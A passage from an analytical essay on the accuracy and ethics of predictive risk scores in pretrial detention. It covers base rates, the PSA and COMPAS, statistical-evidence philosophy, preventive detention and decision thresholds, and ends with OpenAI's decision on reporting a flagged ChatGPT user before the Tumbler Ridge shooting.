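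This weakness can be easy to miss in published evaluations because they often report the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well a tool ranks people. For violence, it is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who is later arrested for violence has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who is not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The PSA's violence score had an AUC of 0.664 in Kentucky, which DeMichele and colleagues classify as "good" by the standards of criminal justice research, yet 97% of the violence flags in the same data were wrong.

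Both results can be true because the AUC compares one violent defendant with one non-violent defendant, as if the two were equally common. A Kentucky judge sees about 90 non-violent defendants for each violent one. Pollanen estimates that high-risk flags from a tool with an AUC of 0.70 would be right about 70% of the time if half of defendants were going to be violent, and about 10% of the time if 3% were.

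Much better tools have the same problem. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* cites results for OxMIV, which calculates the risk of violent crime among people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. OxMIV flagged 62% of those who became violent and 6% of those who did not. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 10, well above Pollanen's range for pretrial tools, yet only 11% of the people it flagged became violent.

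### How heavier policing weakens a flag

Most of the PSA's inputs are records of earlier contact with the police and courts. Where police stop and arrest people often, residents who would never hurt anyone are more likely to have such a record, so a record is weaker evidence that someone is dangerous.

Pollanen illustrates this with two invented groups and a tool that counts ten yes-or-no risk markers, such as a past arrest. In each group, 3% of people will commit violence, and the pattern of markers among them is the same in both groups. Among everyone else, each marker is present in 15% of people in the less policed group and 35% of people in the more policed group.

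| | Less policed | More policed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False alarm rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 11% |
| Number needed to detain | 1.6 | 9.1 |

He also proves more generally that, under his assumptions, the tool's highest likelihood ratio at any threshold is lower in the more policed group than in the other. The assumptions are strong. Both groups must have the same true rate of violence, violent people must have the same markers in both, and the tool must only count markers. The proof also assumes that the markers are independent, though the example allows a moderate correlation. If violent people in the more policed group also have more markers, the gap in positive predictive value shrinks from about sixfold to about fivefold.

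The example shows the direction of the effect but probably exaggerates its size. A likelihood ratio of 57 in the less policed group is about ten times the highest that Pollanen attributes to any current tool. His check against real data is also weak. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the false alarm rate for violence. This fits his theory but, as he acknowledges, does not show that policing caused the difference.

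Kentucky's records support half of the prediction. The PSA's violence flag had a likelihood ratio of about 2 for Black defendants and 3 for white defendants, calculated from the published rates. But flags on Black defendants were correct slightly more often, about 3.6% of the time compared with 2.8% for white defendants, because recorded violent re-arrests were nearly twice as common among Black defendants. Pollanen's assumption of equal base rates therefore does not hold in these records, though they can't establish whether actual rates of violence are equal, because heavier policing also produces more re-arrests.

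The same arithmetic explains a long dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool had given medium or high scores to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had given low scores to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's maker, defended it with other measures, including how often a medium or high score was correct, which was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Both sets of figures accurately describe ProPublica's data. When recorded base rates differ between groups, a tool's flags can be correct equally often in each group only if its likelihood ratio is lower in the group with the higher base rate. In that case, its false positive rate, its false negative rate or both must differ between the groups. Barenstein's correction lowers the shares of correct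 flags to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants, but the racial gap in error rates remains.

### Which objections survive

All these figures are based on arrests or charges rather than offences. According to survey data cited by Moore and colleagues, police hear about only 52% of aggravated assaults and 34% of rapes and sexual assaults, so some people who appear to be false alarms did commit violence. Arrests can also overcount offences. In a Los Angeles study, fewer than a third of pretrial re-arrests had led to a conviction. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but most flags would still be wrong unless the undercount were enormous. With a likelihood ratio of 4, a flag is right half the time when one defendant in five will be violent. If police arrest 3% of defendants for violence, they would have to miss about six in seven violent defendants for the true rate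 to be that high. Poor records might also make a tool look less accurate than it is, though nobody can say by how much.

The objection Pollanen takes most seriously is that base rates come only from people whom judges released. If judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the true base rate is higher than the recorded one, and a tool needs a lower likelihood ratio than the recorded rate implies. He cites this as a reason to call his analysis conservative, but it makes the analysis less so.

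His numerical reply is better. Even if the base rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the required ratio would still be about 16. He also cites a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang in which releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point, although that is weak evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain. A more demanding test comes from Kentucky, where courts detained 31.5% of defendants. For one in five of all defendants to be violent, about 61% of those detained would have had to commit violence if released.

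That calculation assumes that the tool works equally well on everyone, which may be wrong. Moore and colleagues point out that the PSA could separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well overall but look mediocre among those released, because judges had already detained the riskiest defendants. Pollanen answers that judges who can identify those defendants don't need the tool. But this part of the objection stands, because New Mexico's judges see the PSA scores, which may have helped them choose whom to detain.

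The bound is much less severe for common outcomes, as Pollanen accepts. If 25% of defendants will be arrested for something, 57% of flags will be correct at a likelihood ratio of 4. Actual results can be lower. At the PSA's highest scores in Kentucky, 26.3% of defendants had a new arrest of any kind and 32.1% missed a hearing. A court that detains someone to prevent violence cannot rely on the tool's accuracy at predicting shoplifting or missed hearings.

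The same bound applies to predictions made by people. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle's *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* calls these tools "virtually useless for identifying who will commit violence". Desmarais and colleagues reply that the tools do predict new violent crime, and that decades of research have found statistical predictions more accurate than unaided human ones. Both sides have a point, since a flag that indicates triple the risk is informative but still cannot identify which individuals will be violent.

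Data from New Mexico give some idea of how well people predict violence without such a formula. Prosecutors asked judges to detain 1,411 defendants whom the judges released, and later charged 4% of them with a violent felony, barely more than the 3% among all released defendants. These figures may understate the prosecutors' skill because they exclude defendants whom the judges agreed to detain. Still, they give no reason to think that courts would detain more accurately if they stopped using the tool.

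A judge can, however, hear evidence that no formula includes, such as a defendant's boast that he will kill a witness. If a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4 and independent evidence has a ratio of 8, the combined ratio is 32, which gives about an even chance at a 3% base rate. Detaining a particular person can therefore still be justified under Pollanen's result, but most of the justification has to come from something other than the flag.

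A tool that cannot justify detention may still help courts decide whom to release. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* cites a meta-analysis by Fazel and colleagues in which predictions of high risk for violence were correct about 41% of the time at the median, and predictions of low risk more than 90% of the time. Pollanen's argument does not rule out this use, but high accuracy about low-risk people is easy to achieve when violence is rare. In Kentucky, 99.0% of cases without a violence flag had no violent arrest, compared with 98.9% of all cases, so the absence of a flag gave judges almost no information.

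The PSA's six-point scores are more useful for this purpose. Police made a new arrest in 3.9% of Kentucky cases with the lowest new-arrest score, compared with 10.6% of cases overall. A court could reasonably release people with that score quickly and with few conditions.

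## Whether a person detained on a sound prediction has been wronged

Suppose a court's risk tool is well calibrated, so that of every 100 people it rates at a 30% risk of violence, about 30 would commit violence if released. That would be far better than the violence flags in Kentucky. A judge detains a defendant with this rating, and he spends six months in jail before his trial. He insists that he would not have hurt anyone. He is probably right, since about 70 in 100 people with his rating would not have, but nobody can find out because he was detained.

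A person detained on a sound prediction could make three complaints. The factual complaint is that they would not have offended. The evidential complaint is that a score was not good enough evidence to detain them, whatever they would have done. The complaint of principle is that the state should not detain people for predicted crimes, however good its evidence.

If the factual complaint is true, his detention is wrongful because it rests on a factual error. Angela Lipps says the same of hers, but unlike her, he can have no records to support his claim. Even if he is right, that would not show that the tool was faulty, because a 30% rating implies that most people who receive it are harmless. The other two complaints concern the grounds for detention, and he can argue them without knowing what he would have done.

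### Statistics as evidence against a person

The evidential complaint draws on an older debate about trials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen was one of several writers who devised cases in which guilt is highly probable but a verdict against the defendant still seems wrong. His best-known case concerns gatecrashers. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) discuss a version of it in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, in which 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium but only ten of them bought tickets. John attended, and there is no other evidence about him. The same argument can be applied to risk scores.

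1. The attendance figures make it 99% probable that John did not pay.
2. A court could find against John on a video recording that made his guilt equally probable.
3. A court should not find against him on the attendance figures alone.
4. Evidence can therefore make guilt very probable without justifying action against a person.
5. A risk score is the same kind of evidence as the attendance figures.
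6. A court should therefore not detain anyone on a risk score alone, however accurate the score is.

The arithmetic is correct, and courts do treat the two kinds of evidence differently. Enoch and colleagues give the example of a witness who is 70% reliable at identifying buses. A court will accept her testimony that the bus in an accident belonged to the Blue Bus Company, but it will usually refuse to find against the company merely because it owns 70% of the buses in the area. The claim that courts are right to do this rests on an intuition, though most lawyers share it. The argument extends to risk scores only if they lack whatever the attendance figures lack.

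According to Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, purely statistical evidence lacks a causal connection with what the defendant did. She imagines a Mrs Smith, who breaks both legs swerving to avoid a taxi at night and sues Red Cab because it operated six in ten of the cabs in town. A witness's report that the taxi looked red would be "individualized" evidence, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red. Evidence that Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening would also count, because the party would explain the accident. So would a report that a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on shortly afterwards and that its driver seemed drunk, since his drunkenness could explain both that crash and Mrs Smith's accident. Red Cab's market share neither explains the accident nor results from it.

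Thomson does not think that individualized evidence always makes guilt more probable. In another of her cases, Tice and Simonson independently shoot at a man they both hate. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the man. The probability that it was Tice's is 95%. In a survey Thomson cites, more than two-thirds of judges equated proof beyond reasonable doubt with a probability of 95% or less. Yet it seems wrong to convict Tice of murder rather than attempted murder. Thomson argues that if the jury did so and was right, that would be just luck.

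### Applying the tests to a face match and a risk score

A face match is individualized evidence by Thomson's test, because if the suspect committed the crime, his face produced the image that the software matched. But individualized evidence can be weak. Mrs Smith saw that a cab was coming towards her, which is individualized evidence that a cab caused the accident but not that a red one did. Similarly, an image that matches 200 people in a large gallery is evidence that the culprit looks like them, but it gives police no reason to choose one of them over the others. Officers who arrest one of the 200 on the match alone are reasoning much as John's accusers did, but are far less likely to be right.

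A risk score is harder to classify. A defendant's past and future violence may have a common cause, such as a quick temper or a long feud, and Thomson counts evidence with that kind of link as individualized. She accepts that statistics can qualify too. If a company's workforce differs sharply from the local population, the figures may be individualized evidence that it refused someone a job because of race, since an intention to discriminate would explain both. The point that the Public Safety Assessment can add for being 20 or younger looks more like a cab company's market share, although someone might argue that youth itself makes people impulsive. Her test therefore does not rule out risk scores altogether, but a court applying it would have to consider whether each input is related to why this defendant might be violent.

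Enoch and colleagues propose a different test, which they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if its holder would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who concludes that their lottery ticket lost only from the million-to-one odds would believe the same thing if the ticket had won. Someone who checked the numbers in a newspaper probably would not, because the newspaper would have printed different numbers. The finding against John is insensitive because the attendance figures would have been practically the same if he had paid.

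A risk score fails this test. The defendant's age and record were fixed before the judge's decision, so his rating would have been the same whether or not he was going to offend. But much better evidence, such as a man's threat to kill a witness, seems to fail too, because he would have made the threat even if he was later going to change his mind. A test that excludes such a threat is too strict for decisions about prevention.

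A correct face match passes the sensitivity test. If the suspect had not committed the crime, the camera would have recorded someone else's face, and the software would probably not have picked him out. Enoch and colleagues say much the same about DNA evidence. Yet in the earlier example of a search through 200 million images, only about one match in 200 was correct. An officer therefore cannot use sensitivity to judge whether a match is reliable enough for an arrest.

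The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a related test called safety, which a belief fails if it could easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their own account against him. The choice of test makes no difference for the defendant in jail, because the belief that he would have been violent could very easily be false.

### The reply that all evidence is probabilistic

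Critics of these distinctions reply that all evidence is probabilistic. Of 100 buses that the witness identifies as belonging to Blue Bus, about 30 belong to other companies, so relying on her produces as many errors as relying on market share. Enoch and colleagues accept that the error rate matters more to the law than the difference in sensitivity. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their own children, one that convicts only on evidence that meets a philosophical standard such as sensitivity, and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the less accurate system would be a kind of fetishism.

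They still think courts should be wary of statistical evidence because it affects people's incentives. If John knows that 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and that a court will convict him on that figure, he has no reason to buy a ticket.

This argument has less force against risk scores, because they leave the ordinary deterrent in place. A defendant released by the judge will be punished for a new offence only if there is evidence that he committed one. He cannot avoid detention by deciding to behave well, since he cannot change his age or record today, but a score based on past convictions may give people a reason to avoid acquiring them. Enoch and colleagues also suggest that people may have no initial objection to using statistics to decide on precautions against harm.

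The gatecrasher argument also fails to settle the defendant's case for a simpler reason. A court that finds against John asserts that he did not pay, whereas a judge who detains someone at a 30% risk asserts only that he has a 30% chance of being violent. The records of many similar people are good evidence for that claim. The gatecrasher argument is a fair criticism of officials who treat "high risk" as if it meant "will offend". When they don't, the dispute is about whether a risk of this size can, in principle, justify detention at all.

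### The case for preventive detention

States already confine some people who have done nothing wrong. If a nurse has been treating Ebola patients, health officials may isolate her in case she is infected. The philosopher Derk Pereboom, who denies that people have the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment, argues that a state can confine dangerous criminals on similar grounds. Caruso, in *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, develops this quarantine analogy using public health ethics. He would combine preventive detention with rehabilitation and with changes to the social conditions that lead to crime.

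The quarantine analogy is a good answer to the claim that the state must never confine a harmless person. Many people in quarantine turn out not to be infected, and few would call quarantine unjust for that reason alone. Pereboom and Caruso write mainly about people who have committed crimes, but an argument from danger does not depend on a conviction. It could justify detaining a defendant before trial, or a dangerous person whom nobody has accused of anything.

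American law permits preventive detention without denying free will. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allows federal courts to detain some defendants before trial because they are dangerous, even if they are unlikely to flee. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), Anthony Salerno, an alleged Mafia boss, argued that this was punishment without a conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. It held that detention is regulation rather than punishment if the legislature did not intend to punish, and if the detention serves a legitimate purpose and is not excessive for that purpose. The Court found that Congress wanted to protect the public and had limited the law to serious charges. The government had to prove at a hearing, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would reasonably ensure public safety. Defendants had a right to a lawyer and a prompt appeal, and the law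 on speedy trials limited how long they could be held.

The ruling in United States v. Salerno gives only limited support to detention based on a score. Salerno had challenged the whole law, so the Court only had to find that it could be valid in some cases. The Court set no minimum level of risk for detention. The evidence against Salerno was also specific to him, including wiretaps and the expected testimony of witnesses who linked him to two murder conspiracies.

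Another argument concerns the potential victims. If a court releases 100 defendants who each have a 30% risk of committing violence, about 30 of them will do so, and their victims will have had no say in the decision. Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen argue that citizens have a right to protection from crime, and that a state that releases a dangerous defendant is directly responsible for the harm he does.

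Mayson, in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), replies that this argument assumes its conclusion. The state is to blame for releasing someone only if it had the right to keep him. If the quarantined nurse went home and assaulted her partner a week later, nobody would hold the health officials who released her responsible, because they had no authority to confine her to prevent an assault. The victims' interests are still a strong reason to prevent violence, and a state that has no right to detain someone can supervise him, warn him or offer him help.

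### How a dangerous person differs from a carrier of disease

The main difference between a carrier and a defendant is that a defendant can choose not to do harm, while an infected nurse cannot choose to stop being infectious. Mayson cites the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, who describes a traditional liberal principle that the state should leave responsible adults free to decide how to act and may coerce them only once they embark on a crime. Detaining someone earlier treats him as if he had already decided to commit the crime.

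Pereboom and Caruso can answer that nobody controls their choices in the way desert would require. Even if they are right, the difference between a defendant and a carrier matters. A threat of punishment, a curfew or a place in a drug treatment programme can change what a person decides to do, but not the course of an infection. The state therefore has more alternatives to detention for a defendant than for a carrier, and more reason to try them first.

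The objection weakens as the danger becomes more certain. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented in *Salerno*, still found it hard to accept that the government could not detain someone virtually certain to kill innocent people in the immediate future. At a 30% risk, though, most of the people detained would have chosen not to do the harm predicted.

The nurse and everyone around her will also learn during quarantine whether she was infected, because Ebola symptoms normally appear within three weeks. But the defendant's six months in jail do not reveal what he would have done if released.

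### Equally dangerous people whom the state leaves alone

Mayson imagines a state that runs a risk tool on everyone who visits its motor vehicle office. The tool identifies visitors with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months, and the state detains them for a short time. The figure is realistic, since it was the re-arrest rate for defendants whom one Florida tool classed as high risk. Most people would probably find the scheme outrageous. Mayson asks why the state may then detain a defendant who poses the same risk. Her "parity principle" holds that it has no more authority to detain him than to detain the visitor.

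The defendant differs from an equally risky visitor in that he faces a criminal charge. The charge may well be evidence that he is dangerous, but the tool's 16% figure already reflects it, so the charge would need some moral weight of its own to justify treating him differently. Perhaps someone who has probably committed a crime has a weaker claim to be left alone. Mayson objects that this would deprive him of liberty for an offence that nobody has proved. Fewer than 70% of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction.

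The *Salerno* dissenters had made related points. Justice Thurgood Marshall considered a defendant whom a court had detained as dangerous and a jury then acquitted. The state would have to release him, even though the evidence that he was dangerous might not have changed and he had been just as innocent in law before his trial. Stevens argued that evidence of imminent danger strong enough to justify emergency detention should justify it whether or not the person faces a charge.

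A defender of pretrial detention could point instead to practical differences. Courts already have defendants in front of them, and a trial date limits how long detention can last. Mayson doubts that such differences make detaining defendants clearly less burdensome, but she admits that this argument is speculative, and it is the least convincing part of her case. Seizing drivers who had come to renew a licence would surely cause more fear and disruption than keeping some defendants in jail. But the state and the wider public would bear most of that extra fear and disruption, so it does not explain why six months of a defendant's liberty should count for less than a driver's.

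A state could comply with the parity principle by releasing more defendants or by detaining more people who face no charge. Mayson accepts that a high enough risk might justify detaining people in either group. Drawing on existing law, she suggests that the minimum would be a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months. Whether 30% is enough depends on how a court weighs the harms, but a judge can use her principle to check the answer, because a judge who would detain this defendant should also be willing to detain a driver with the same rating.

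### Prevention and punishment

Some philosophers have asked whether the state could go further and punish people before they offend. Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells an example by Christopher New. Algy plans to break the speed limit at 10:31 the next morning. He tells Ben, who issues speeding tickets, that he will pay the fine if the ticket comes before the offence but will flee the country if it comes afterwards. Ben issues the ticket, Algy's wife pays by cheque, and Algy speeds the next morning. New suggests that we may refrain from such "prepunishment" only because we don't know enough about the future, and not because any moral rule forbids it.

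Saul Smilansky replied that Algy is innocent until he speeds, and that respecting him means leaving him the chance to change his mind. As the philosopher Ryan Lake explains, Smilansky later argued that prepunishment is hard to reject for compatibilists, who believe that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier events determined them.

Greene (2022) argues in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* that the law already prepunishes people sometimes when it punishes attempted crimes. If so, either those punishments are wrong or prepunishment is more compatible with ordinary morality than its critics suppose. But someone guilty of an attempt has at least begun to carry out a crime, whereas the defendant with the 30% rating may have taken no step towards the violence the court fears.

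New's argument cannot justify detaining him. It applies only when we know that the offence will happen, and a 30% probability is far from knowledge. Algy also commits the offence he was punished for, whereas successful detention prevents the offence, leaving nothing to punish. Supporters of preventive detention therefore need to show that it is not punishment. The usual distinction is that punishment condemns someone for an act, while prevention only reduces a danger and implies no blame. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) suggests that in practice prepunishment often "masquerades" as preventive detention, though there may be real differences between them.

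If preventive detention is not punishment, its conditions should be better than a prison's. The law upheld in *Salerno* required jails to keep these detainees apart from convicts, but only "to the extent practicable". The quarantine analogy implies that detainees are owed much more. A nurse in quarantine gives up her freedom to protect other people, so they owe her decent conditions and compensation for lost wages. A defendant detained for public safety has the same claim, and he may lose his job and home as well as his wages.

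The philosopher Kelly McCormick has questioned whether Caruso's model can respect the dignity of both offenders and their victims, and Caruso (2023) defends it. Their dispute is no reason to deny this defendant compensation, because the violence the court feared never happened and so has no victims. Paying all 100 people with his rating would mean paying about 30 who would have been violent. But the state detained all 100 because it could not tell which of them would be violent, so it can hardly use that inability to justify paying none of them.

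## Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Whether a 30% risk of violence is enough to detain someone depends on how bad it is to jail a harmless person compared with releasing a violent one. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can turn that comparison into a risk threshold, but the comparison has to come from elsewhere. Jurists, statisticians, police forces and survey respondents have all made such comparisons, and AI companies have recently done so when deciding which users to report to the police.

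### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the probability that a person will do serious harm if nobody acts. Let *A* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning action against a harmless person, and let *M* be the cost of a miss. An official who acts makes a mistake only if the person is harmless, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*A*. An official who does nothing makes a mistake only if the person is dangerous, so the expected cost of doing nothing is *pM*. Acting is the better choice when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*A*, which rearranges to

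*p* > *A*/(*A* + *M*).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on either.

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. Equal weights give 50%, the benchmark that Pollanen borrows from the civil standard of proof. The defendant with the 30% rating would go free under Blackstone's weights or equal weights, but under the twenty-to-one weights he would be jailed, along with people only a sixth as likely to be violent.

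Blackstone was writing about punishment for past crimes, so a court need not use his ratio when it detains someone to prevent a future crime. American law doesn't set a different ratio for such cases. As Pollanen notes, standards for pretrial detention vary by jurisdiction, and courts often do not express dangerousness as a probability.

We can also use the formula to infer how a court weighs the two errors. A court that knowingly detains someone at probability *p* must think a miss is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a false alarm.

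| Person detained | Probability of violence | A miss must be at least this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant with the 30% rating | 30% | 2.3 |
| New Mexico defendant with the top new-arrest score and a violence flag | 7% | 13 |
| Kentucky defendant with a violence flag | 3% | 32 |

These ratios could be reasonable when detention is short. A judge might well think a violent felony is 13 times as bad as holding a harmless man for two days, but would find it much harder to think the felony 13 times as bad as holding him for six months. *A* grows with the length of detention, so a probability that justifies a weekend in custody may not justify months in custody awaiting trial.

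The weights also determine how informative a flag has to be to justify acting on it. At a 3% base rate, the required likelihood ratio is 32 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1.6 if a miss is twenty times as bad.

### The least risky person detained

The threshold applies to each person separately, whereas positive predictive value is an average over everyone flagged. Suppose a court detains 160 defendants, of whom 100 have a 6% risk of violence, 50 have a 20% risk and 10 have a 60% risk. On average, 22 would be violent, so the positive predictive value is about 14%.

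If the court's weights imply a threshold of 10%, the average risk among the jailed defendants is above it, but the hundred defendants at 6%, who are most of the group, should not be in jail. The ten most dangerous defendants raise the average. A positive predictive value below the threshold therefore shows that some detentions are unjustified, but a value above it does not show that all of them are justified.

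The ratios in the table above are minimums for the same reason. Some people with a Kentucky violence flag presumably pose less than a 3% risk, and a court that detains them needs a ratio higher than 32 to justify it.

### How people have chosen the weights

Software trained to make as few errors as possible treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. When violence is rare, it will label almost everyone safe. The American statistician Richard Berk, who has built forecasting tools for criminal justice agencies, avoids this by first asking officials how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one miss. His published work has used ratios such as ten to one and twenty to one. He then trains a random forest, a model in which hundreds of decision trees vote on each case, and adjusts how often violent cases appear in the trees' training data until false alarms outnumber misses by roughly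 the agreed ratio.

In the late 2010s, police in Durham, England, used a random forest called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help decide whom to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. It sorted people under arrest by their risk of reoffending within two years. Its developers called an overestimate of risk a "cautious" error and an underestimate a "dangerous" one, and they deliberately made cautious errors more likely. These labels make overestimates sound safer, although an overestimate could deny someone a place on the programme and leave them with a criminal record. Durham had stopped using the tool by 2021.

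Berk's question exposes a value judgement that developers can otherwise make without telling anyone. But the number of false alarms per miss is different from how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. At the invented checkpoint described earlier, the middle threshold produced 95 false alarms and 10 misses, close enough to ten to one to satisfy officials who had asked for that ratio. Lowering the threshold would add about 24 false alarms for each extra wanted person caught, while raising it would prevent about five false alarms for each extra miss. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three for anyone who thinks a miss is between five and 24 times as bad as a false alarm. Officials need to see how each change of threshold would affect both kinds of error, which the totals for a single threshold don't show.

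Berk put his question to officials, who will probably never spend a night in the jails they send people to. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to imagine being both the person in jail and the victim of a crime. Their questions included how much time in jail would be as bad as a burglary, and whether the respondent would rather spend a month in jail or be burgled.

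Economists usually compare harms like these by asking what people would pay to avoid them. In The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail*, the researchers explain that they rejected that method because what a dollar is worth to someone depends on how much money they have. They based their own approach partly on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society.

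The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers varied little by race, gender or social class. People who had been in jail or had been victims of crime gave similar answers, which suggests that the others were not just misjudging what jail is like. Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth used a similar method to study when a sentence becomes excessive, and also found that many respondents were surprisingly averse to incarceration.

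Stevenson and Mayson ask whether preventing one robbery justifies detaining ten people for three months. If the harm of jail grows in proportion to time, the median answers to their survey imply that those 900 days in jail are as bad as 300 robberies.

The formula *A*/(*A* + *M*) counts no harm when a court detains someone who really would have been violent. The researchers use a stricter rule. They argue that because American law forbids punishment before trial, that person's suffering in jail must count in full. If *D* is the harm that detention does to anyone, guilty or innocent, detention is justified only when *pM* exceeds *D*, so the threshold is *D*/*M*. For a month in jail and an aggravated assault, the two harms are equal, so the threshold is 100%, compared with 50% under the more lenient formula.

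Existing tools reach neither. In one evaluation of COMPAS that the article cites, police re-arrested only 2.5% of the highest-risk group for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail forty such people for a month to prevent one violent offence. The article concludes that detention for dangerousness should be rare, yet American jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on a given day.

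That conclusion is persuasive for burglary, robbery and ordinary assault. It is less secure for the few defendants who are likely to kill someone, because how much worse a death is than an assault can't be expressed well in days of jail. The answers are also hypothetical, and the median doesn't show that some people would gladly spend a week in jail to avoid a robbery. But a month's detention at a 2.5% risk would be justified only if the survey were wrong by a factor of about 40 under the paper's rule, or 39 under the lenient one.

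### Objections to trading one harm for the other

The most obvious objection to the formula is that the two harms it weighs fall on different people. A jailed defendant gains nothing when someone else is spared an assault. Asking each respondent to imagine both roles is partly a reply to this objection. In *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast interview with Stevenson, the host Risa Goluboff credits the design with making people ask how each harm would affect them personally.

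The design corrects for a bias in whose suffering counts. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts give detainees' welfare less weight, perhaps because defendants are disproportionately poor, Black and brown, while the public pictures crime victims as white and wealthy. The design does less to ensure that the harm is distributed fairly. Someone who might turn out to be either the detainee or the victim could accept a small risk of jail in return for a smaller risk of assault, but would want to know whether the jail time would always fall on the same neighbourhoods. Total harm doesn't show who bears it, and compensating detainees would only partly address the unfairness.

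People who object to preventive detention in principle will reject any trade-off between one person's liberty and another's safety. But a detention that causes more harm than it prevents is hard to defend on any view, even if a net reduction in harm is not enough to justify one. Someone who believes in rights can use the formula as a first test and then add others.

Some people would instead give the defendant's suffering less weight, arguing that he probably helped create the danger. Stevenson and Mayson answer that this conflicts with the presumption of innocence. But they concede that it can seem unjust to give exactly equal weight to a man and the woman he has credibly threatened, and they do not reconcile the two points.

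Detention may also cause crime. In *Research roundup*, written for the Prison Policy Initiative, an American advocacy group, Nam-Sonenstein (2024) argues that pretrial jail increases later offending and reduces court attendance compared with release, starting with the first day. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022) raises the same possibility more cautiously. It cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies comparing custody with community sanctions, but these are mostly sentences imposed after conviction, so the evidence about people awaiting trial is indirect.

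The formula can accommodate the effect. If detention gives each detainee an extra probability *h* of committing an equally serious crime later, it adds *hM* to the cost of acting, and the threshold becomes

(*A* + *hM*)/(*A* + *M*).

If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, an *h* of 5% doubles the threshold from 4.8% to 9.5%. The effect of *h* on the threshold grows with the weight given to a miss, so this research should matter most to people who care most about preventing crime.

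### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

AI companies face the same choice when a chatbot user writes about violence. They can't detain anyone, but they can ban the user, tell the police or do nothing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

OpenAI had already made such a decision that June. Over several days, a user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the account, and OpenAI had human reviewers decide whether the user had broken its rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street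 Journal reporting. The managers decided not to, and the company banned the account.

OpenAI's test for reporting a user to police was whether the user posed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company says it saw no planning that met the test. In a statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), it said it kept the test strict because police who arrive unannounced can distress an account holder and reports to police raise privacy concerns.

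On 10 February 2026, the user, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people, where she killed five students and a staff member before apparently shooting herself. The software had correctly flagged her eight months earlier, and the miss occurred when people decided not to act on the flag.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have saved anyone. Police had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. The man who murdered three girls in Southport, England, in 2024 had been referred three times to Prevent, the British counter-extremism programme. If action prevents only a fraction *e* of attacks, the term for a miss in the formula shrinks to *eM* and the threshold rises.

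The police knew things that OpenAI did not. A reviewer who read the chats saw disturbing descriptions of violence, but an officer who read them alongside a record of mental health visits and guns in the house might have seen a much higher risk. This is a good reason for a company to report users at a lower probability of violence than the police would need to detain them.

The requirement that the risk be imminent is harder to defend once the company has decided to ban the user. If an attack is months away, there is normally time to wait for better evidence, but by closing the account the company loses its best source of that evidence. In this case the user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her.

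### The changed rule

Sixteen days after the killings, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) said the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be about to commit violence without ever discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. She said that mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases, and that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rules.

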